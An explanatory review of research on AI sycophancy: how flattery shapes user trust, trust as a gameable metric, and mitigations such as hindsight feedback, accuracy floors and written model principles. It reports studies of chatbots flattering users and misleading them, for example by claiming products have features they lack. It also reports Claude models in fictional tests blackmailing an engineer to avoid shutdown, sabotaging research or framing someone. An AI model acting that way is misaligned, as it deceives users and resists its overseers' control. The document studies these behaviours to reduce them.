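Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by adding a second step that removed approving language from its replies. In a test with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Some of the effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have occurred because the disapproving chatbot made people more contrite.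 But the two groups of researchers asked about different things, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

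The preference also lasted in another of their studies, in which people discussed personal dilemmas with one of the three chatbots 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than others found theirs and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would have helped little here, unless people tire of flattery only after months. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They had no obvious reason to blame the chatbot for this and rate it lower.

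In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss three policies with, including a four-day working week. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already agreeable. On one set of questions, the ordinary version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time.

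In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Yet people trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, and did not trust the strongly sycophantic one significantly less. They hadn't seen its failures, because they were discussing matters of opinion. The instructions also changed the chatbots' manner, so people may have objected to how the accurate version disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself.

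### When flattery lowers trust

Flattery is easier to catch when a question has a right answer. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. People gave their own answer to each question before they could consult a chatbot, which was either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with whatever the user said. They had to use the chatbot for the first question, but it was optional for the other two. Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeing version.

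Even those 29 may not have relied on the chatbot much, because a user who kept their first answer counted as following the chatbot if it had repeated that answer. Of the 16 who stuck with the agreeing version and never learned the correct answers, 15 called its responses unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

Self-reported trust fell significantly only among people who had learned the correct answers. This suggests that finding out about the errors mattered, but with only about 25 people in each subgroup, the study could easily have missed a smaller fall in the others. Carro says the study also exaggerated the flattery, and many participants blamed the unusual instructions they had been told to enter. Carro excluded 70 participants (41%). Some had not followed the instructions, but others had met a supposedly sycophantic chatbot that gave accurate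 answers, and dropping those cases made the flattery in the remaining sample more blatant.

A chatbot's tone can reveal flattery even when nobody can check its answer. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. It either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. The table shows how authentic people found the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

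| Chatbot's tone | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Participants found a chatbot's agreement less authentic when it came with praise than when it didn't. One participant who got both agreement and praise compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, thought it agreed because he was making good points.

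Participants who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. But Sun and Wang estimated this link from participants' answers and did not directly compare overall trust in the four chatbots, so the study is weaker evidence about trust than about authenticity. Praise also had the benefit of making the chatbot seem more like a social being, and participants who saw it that way trusted it more. Participants rated the praising chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81).

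Other evidence also suggests that tone affects trust. Rehani and colleagues developed a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy and found that it had three components. People trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious, for example by flattering the user excessively or trying to win their favor. They trusted it more if it seemed excited to talk, while uncritical agreement had no clear link with trust. These people were reading someone else's conversation, where flattery may be easier to spot than in one's own. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval increased trust in the AI's integrity by an estimated 0.57 points less when the tone was warm, although the range of uncertainty extends almost to zero.

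A question's having a right answer helps users judge a chatbot only if they can recognise that answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices a technical problem to solve with a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy. Participants noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot offered more alternative ideas, but they mostly failed to see how sycophancy affected its helpfulness and reliability. Some thought the differences came from how they had worded their questions. One participant rated a chatbot unreliable because it had blamed overfitting, a common fault in machine learning, and the participant still didn't believe it. The researchers treat this as relying too little on the chatbot.

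These results are less contradictory than they appear, because flattery reduces trust when something exposes it, such as a known answer, excessive praise or a contradiction. In Carro's experiment, people expected a correct answer and got their own guess back, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment asked about conflicts in which agreement could pass for a fair verdict. Noshin and colleagues quote a ChatGPT user who stopped finding it reliable after it gave one answer and then completely reversed itself the next time. Most people ask a personal question only once, so they never see such a reversal.

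If developers respond to complaints about flattery by removing an assistant's compliments but not its tendency to agree with users, the assistant could seem more honest without being more honest.

### How people react to errors they see

Research on trust after errors began with simpler programs. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to tie their pay to either a statistical program's future forecasts or a human's. People lost confidence in the program faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. Those who had watched the program make forecasts were less likely than others to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human.

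*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found nearly the opposite. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Both findings can be right, because people may expect a lot of a program until they see it fail. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 study, people were willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to correct a program may therefore matter to users as much as its past accuracy.

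People eventually find out whether a forecast was right, but they may never learn whether a chatbot's answer was, so they can keep the high expectations that Logg and colleagues found. That can change when they catch the chatbot being confidently wrong. Carro cites work by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which wrong answers given with too much confidence badly damaged trust, which recovered very slowly.

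### Apologies, explanations and promises

Chatbots apologise readily, but few experiments have tested whether apologies restore trust. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user catches a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot assumes that a woman would like to be a nurse or teacher, invents a research paper, or gets the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between a bare apology, one that explained the cause of the error and one that expressed sympathy.

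People generally preferred the apology that explained the error, but after the biased career advice they preferred the sympathetic one. They had no clear preference after the invented paper, perhaps because users can't tell from an apology whether the next reference will be real. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and the chatbot always went on to correct its mistake. The researchers also chose errors that users could plausibly detect and the chatbot could correct, and left out flattery. Flattery would be awkward to test because a chatbot that admits it was only agreeing with the user is agreeing with the user's complaint.

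Studies of robots have measured trust more directly, with mixed results. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), an apology can help when people blame a failure on a lack of competence. But in one experiment where the robot failed repeatedly, no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust, though trust may not have had time to recover between failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also describes evidence that apologies, explanations and promises work less well with each failure, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler response would have.

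Researchers disagree about whether a machine should accept blame. *When Robots Say No* describes a study in which the explanation that best repaired trust blamed external factors, while *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence for apologies that accept responsibility. The answer may depend partly on how human the machine seems. Ashktorab and colleagues mention an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed their circumstances.

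If explanations are judged only by how much trust they restore, the best one may be false. A chatbot's apology also doesn't change its weights, so the chatbot may repeat the error in the next conversation. A user who forgives it becomes more willing to rely on a system that is no more reliable than before. An apology means more if the developer corrects the fault, but the user usually can't tell whether that has happened.

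### Trust as a measure that can be gamed

Trust is a proxy, as thumbs-up counts are, and it has the same weakness. Some developers may still be tempted to train on trust, or to use trust surveys to choose between versions, because this sounds safer than counting thumbs-up.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users notice half of those errors. If they assume the rest of its answers are right, they will think it is 95% reliable. An update then raises the error rate to 20% but makes the answers so convincing that users notice only one error in ten. They now think it is 98% reliable. A survey would show a rise in trust, even though unnoticed errors have risen from 5% of answers to 18%.

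Algorithm aversion makes this worse. If people lose a lot of trust in a program each time they see it make an error, training on their trust will strongly reward hiding errors. Such training may also discourage admitting uncertainty, as when simulated users in a study by Williams and colleagues gave poor ratings to a chatbot that told them a booking had failed.

Better survey questions may not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues used an established questionnaire that measures trust in ability and trust in integrity separately, and the approving chatbot scored higher on both. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the version that best resisted pressure to accept falsehoods was not the most trusted, so a developer who chose by trust alone would not have released it. How much users trusted each version did not show whether it was trustworthy. A company can also lose trust by withdrawing a flattering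 model, as OpenAI found when it retired GPT-4o.

Trust can still be informative when people can find out that they were wrong. A programmer who has run an assistant's code for a year bases their trust on thousands of small tests, while a lonely person who has talked with an AI companion for a year may trust it mainly because of how the conversations felt.

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

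Harm that never shows up in ratings can still affect a company later, through relatives, journalists, courts and regulators. Character.AI ran a service where people talked to AI companions. In 2024 NBC News reported on a lawsuit, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, that alleged the company was responsible for a teenager's suicide. More lawsuits over the deaths of young users followed.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. It had once been worth over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It also said the service would keep running.

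This sequence of events does not show that users lost trust in Character.AI, let alone that lost trust bankrupted it. A company can run out of money because of legal costs, computing bills or competition while its users remain devoted. The lawsuits' claims are also allegations, and a death that follows months of conversation may have several causes.

The case shows how slowly this kind of feedback reaches developers. A user who has died cannot rate the chatbot, so the complaint comes from a parent after the harm, and a court may take years to decide what the chatbot contributed. About two years passed between the 2024 lawsuit and the bankruptcy. A developer releasing a new version every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace with Composer, would have trained and released about 3,500 versions in that time without a verdict on the first.

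TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that regulators also became involved in the bankruptcy, objecting to treating those conversations as something to sell. The company says users' data will go to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who confided in the chatbots had trusted Character.AI with what they wrote, and had no say in which company would hold it next.

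## How to learn from users without drifting from intended behaviour

Developers can ask users about an answer after they have seen the results. This is slower than collecting a thumbs-up, which takes seconds, but faster than waiting for a court to decide what a chatbot did to someone, which may take years. Developers can also keep the quick ratings but limit how much those ratings change the model, or try to catch a bad version before it reaches many people.

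### Asking after the result is known

People often rate bad advice highly because it raises their hopes and they rate it before learning how it turns out. Waiting for the real result would be slow, and the advice would harm some people in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the result instead, in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer, played by a language model, on three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then decides whether to buy. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot at that point. In the hindsight version, the customer rates it only after a simulation shows whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the products, so exaggeration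 can't improve the result the customer sees.

As ordinary training went on, customers' ratings rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. One chatbot told the customer that two of them had it, while a chatbot with hindsight training said that none did.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored each decision −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

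| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first row, an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots. Only the later rating showed which one had misled people.

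But a buyer can see a screen's resolution after opening the box, while someone who takes advice about a quarrel may never find out whether it was good, so their later rating may be no better informed than their first. People who bought nothing in the experiment also received no further information, so their later ratings could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture results that depend on a long chain of events.

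### Following up weeks later

Anderson and colleagues, who described delusional spirals, want developers to ask willing users how things turned out days or weeks after a conversation. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but hearing it for weeks can keep the user from facing the obvious, even though no single reply looks wrong.

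They describe several ways to turn such outcomes into a reward. The easiest is to score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. A harder method trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The hardest compares whole conversations by whether people later felt regret or saw their situation more clearly. The easier methods are proxies for the last one, and researchers would have to check them against it.

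Real follow-ups also have problems, since people who have stopped using the assistant may not answer, and many things besides the chatbot affect how someone's month goes. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. That is a good reason to measure well-being separately from satisfaction, but it also suggests that a single conversation's effect may be too small to train on.

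### Accuracy floors

When a developer adds approval to a reward, the model can make up for lost accuracy by pleasing people more. A floor prevents this by requiring average accuracy to stay above a set level, however much users like the alternative. In training, the developer can use

$$\text{reward} = \text{approval} + \lambda \times \text{accuracy}$$

and raise the weight λ whenever accuracy falls below the floor, then lower it when there is accuracy to spare.

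In the invented example from the discussion of rewards, a candid response scored 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scored 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. A floor of 0.95 on average accuracy allows flattery in about 8% of responses. With the same starting model and penalty on change, λ has to be about 1.18 to produce that rate.

Now suppose users come to like flattery more, and its lead in approval doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If λ stays at 1.18, flattery rises to 40% and average accuracy falls to 0.76. With the floor, λ rises to 1.85 and flattery stays at 8%. The main weakness of simply giving user signals a low weight, as Meta's researchers recommended for hearts, is that a weight that is safe now may be too high once users' preferences change.

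A model can meet a floor on average accuracy and still seriously harm a few users. A model that always flattered 2% of its users, and flattered the rest 2% of the time, would have an average accuracy of about 0.98 and pass easily. The developer would need a separate floor for vulnerable users, which requires knowing who they are. The accuracy score is also a proxy, and there may be no such score for a question like whether to forgive a friend.

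### A fixed reference model

Developers already penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, but when they retrain repeatedly, they have to decide which version counts as the start. If they compare each version with the one before, small changes add up. In the table, flattery begins at 2% and earns 0.1 more reward than candour, and the strength of the penalty, *b*, is 0.2.

| Number of updates | Flattery if each version stays close to the last | Flattery if each version stays close to the original |
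|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 75% | 3% |

Each step in the middle column would look acceptable to someone who checked only how much the model had changed since the last release. Keeping the model close to a fixed, trusted version prevents these changes from accumulating, but it also preserves that version's faults and limits how much the model can learn. The developer eventually has to choose a newer version as the reference, and that is a good time for people to examine how the model has changed.

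This safeguard can also miss changes that affect few users. If the model flatters every user 20% of the time instead of 2%, the average KL divergence is about 0.30. If it flatters 2% of users every time and everyone else still 2% of the time, the average is only about 0.08. A limit of 0.1 would block the first change and allow the second, although the second could do much more harm to the people it affects. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping the model close to the original does not correct the reward itself.

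### Tests before release

A useful test for sycophancy is to change what the user seems to want while keeping the facts the same. For example, a tester can submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. The same method can reveal whether a model singles out certain users if the tester changes only the stored notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner Mateo.

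Vulnerable people are rare in a random sample of users, so testers have to create test cases involving them deliberately and report the results separately. Simulated users are safer for this than real ones, though their reactions may be less realistic. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to compare which groups of people a model agrees with, challenges or refuses. They further propose testing whole conversations for growing dependence, and rerunning the same scenarios after every major update to reveal gradual changes.

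Small updates need these tests too. OpenAI expected the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to be a fairly subtle update, but after withdrawing it, the company concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. A developer that releases a model every few hours must either rely mostly on automatic tests or release less often.

### Control groups and rollback

Tests before release can't show what a year with a flattering assistant does to people. To find out, a developer could keep a random group of users on an unchanged version and compare them with everyone else. The groups have to be large if the harm is rare. For example, if 1% of users on the old version report some harm, the developer would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%. That is feasible for a service with millions of users but not for a small company.

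How much a control group reveals depends on what the developer measures. Comparing return visits could favour the more flattering version, while asking users about regret or contact with friends might not. It is also hard to justify withholding improvements from the control group for months if the old version gives worse medical answers. The developer would have to fix serious faults for everyone, and after enough fixes the control group would no longer be using the original version.

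If a release goes wrong, the developer needs an earlier version that it can restore quickly and knows to be better. OpenAI restored an earlier version in about a day, but that version was also too agreeable. Even after a developer restores the old weights, ratings of the faulty version may remain in the training data, and notes that version made about users may remain in their stored memories. The developer can remove those ratings only if it recorded which version each one applied to. With a new release every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week could affect more than 30 later versions.

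### Written principles

Developers can also judge a model by written principles instead of users' approval. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

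In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. This is relevant because personal context can make a model agree too readily.

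When a user might later regret a request, such as one to send an angry email, OpenAI's updated Model Spec lets the model point this out and help them think, but the model should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do when the choice is hard. He also finds the new Spec similar in substance to the old one.

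A written rule has no effect unless training and testing enforce it. The earlier Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update it had to withdraw, and the company admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. OpenAI has at least begun to measure the gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes its tests of how well models follow the Spec. Developers have had little independent advice on writing such documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers some and lists eight open problems.

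### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and uses it to explain why Claude should behave in certain ways. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says the document plays a crucial part in training, though Claude may not always live up to it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations make a difference.

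The tests used fictional dilemmas in which Claude could misbehave to achieve a goal, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
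| Similar examples in which Claude also explained its values | About 3% |
| Examples of advising users who faced ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most striking because the training examples least resembled the test. In them, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude gave careful advice in line with its constitution. The result depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

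Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who did this could make a model look safer without making it much safer, and could no longer rely on the test to warn of misbehaviour. The same concern applies to OpenAI's use of its sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5.

These results are about blackmail and sabotage, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery. The advice examples are the most relevant, since people who want to break a rule are often pleased to be told it is allowed. The benefits of the documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for teaching principles first and learning from users afterwards. But the tests do not show whether those principles would hold up under a strong reward for telling people what they want to hear.

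### When models stop accepting corrections

A model that never gives way to its users would pass many sycophancy tests, but it would also ignore users who were right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured separately whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user merely objected, and whether it corrected a wrong answer when given good evidence, such as a note showing that Max Bruch, not Tchaikovsky, composed the piece in question.

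One study tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Before any new training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. All four models corrected themselves less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points, when the same evidence came as the user's own opinion ("I think...") than when it came as a reference note.

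The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On fact-checking questions, this made Llama-3.1 32.9 points less likely to give up a correct answer. But it reduced the model's acceptance of useful corrections even more, making it 53.7 points less likely to accept a correct reference note and 48.9 points less likely to accept the same evidence when it was presented as a user's opinion.

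On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same kind of training cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and made it accept evidence more often. Training on both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Many of the same parts of a model were active in both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

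These models are much smaller than leading assistants, and the evidence was always correct. Users also give models false evidence, so a developer needs to know whether a model can distinguish it from correct evidence. A release test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would reward models for rejecting valid corrections. A better test would include some users who are right and some who offer convincing but false evidence.

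### Well-being and paternalism

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being rather than approval. Users would choose among an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Companies would still use ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising.

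The obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is good for the user. A company may disagree with its customers about religion, risk or family life, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode themselves and could leave it at any time, though they concede that defaults and labels can steer people. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people often choose a sycophantic chatbot when they can, so many of those who would benefit from a coach may never select it. Making the coach the default would reach them, but would also be more paternalistic.

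Well-being measures can go wrong in the same way as thumbs-up counts. An AI coach rewarded for reducing regret might discourage people from changing jobs, because those who stay seldom find out what they missed. Life-satisfaction questionnaires would capture more, but people's answers depend on their mood and what they have come to expect. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and can threaten privacy, but point out that companies already train on engagement and similar proxies, which also affect people's lives and get less scrutiny.

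Others would leave the training alone and change only the product, perhaps by adding a setting that tells the assistant to be more critical. Anderson and colleagues plausibly expect that training a model to please would keep counteracting such an instruction. But in Naveed and Fain's experiment, telling a chatbot to put accuracy first made it much better at resisting pressure. People also trusted it less, so a company might be reluctant to make such a setting the default.

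Ignoring users would also cause serious problems. They know their own circumstances, and their complaints helped OpenAI reduce false answers in GPT-4. A developer that is sure it understands users' interests better than they do could dismiss a justified complaint as a wish for flattery.

OpenAI's new Spec and the proposal for a well-being mode both allow the assistant to disagree and leave the final decision to the user. Whether later outcomes should become part of the reward is a harder question. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. This order is sensible because answers about regret are more likely to remain informative while no model is rewarded for changing them.
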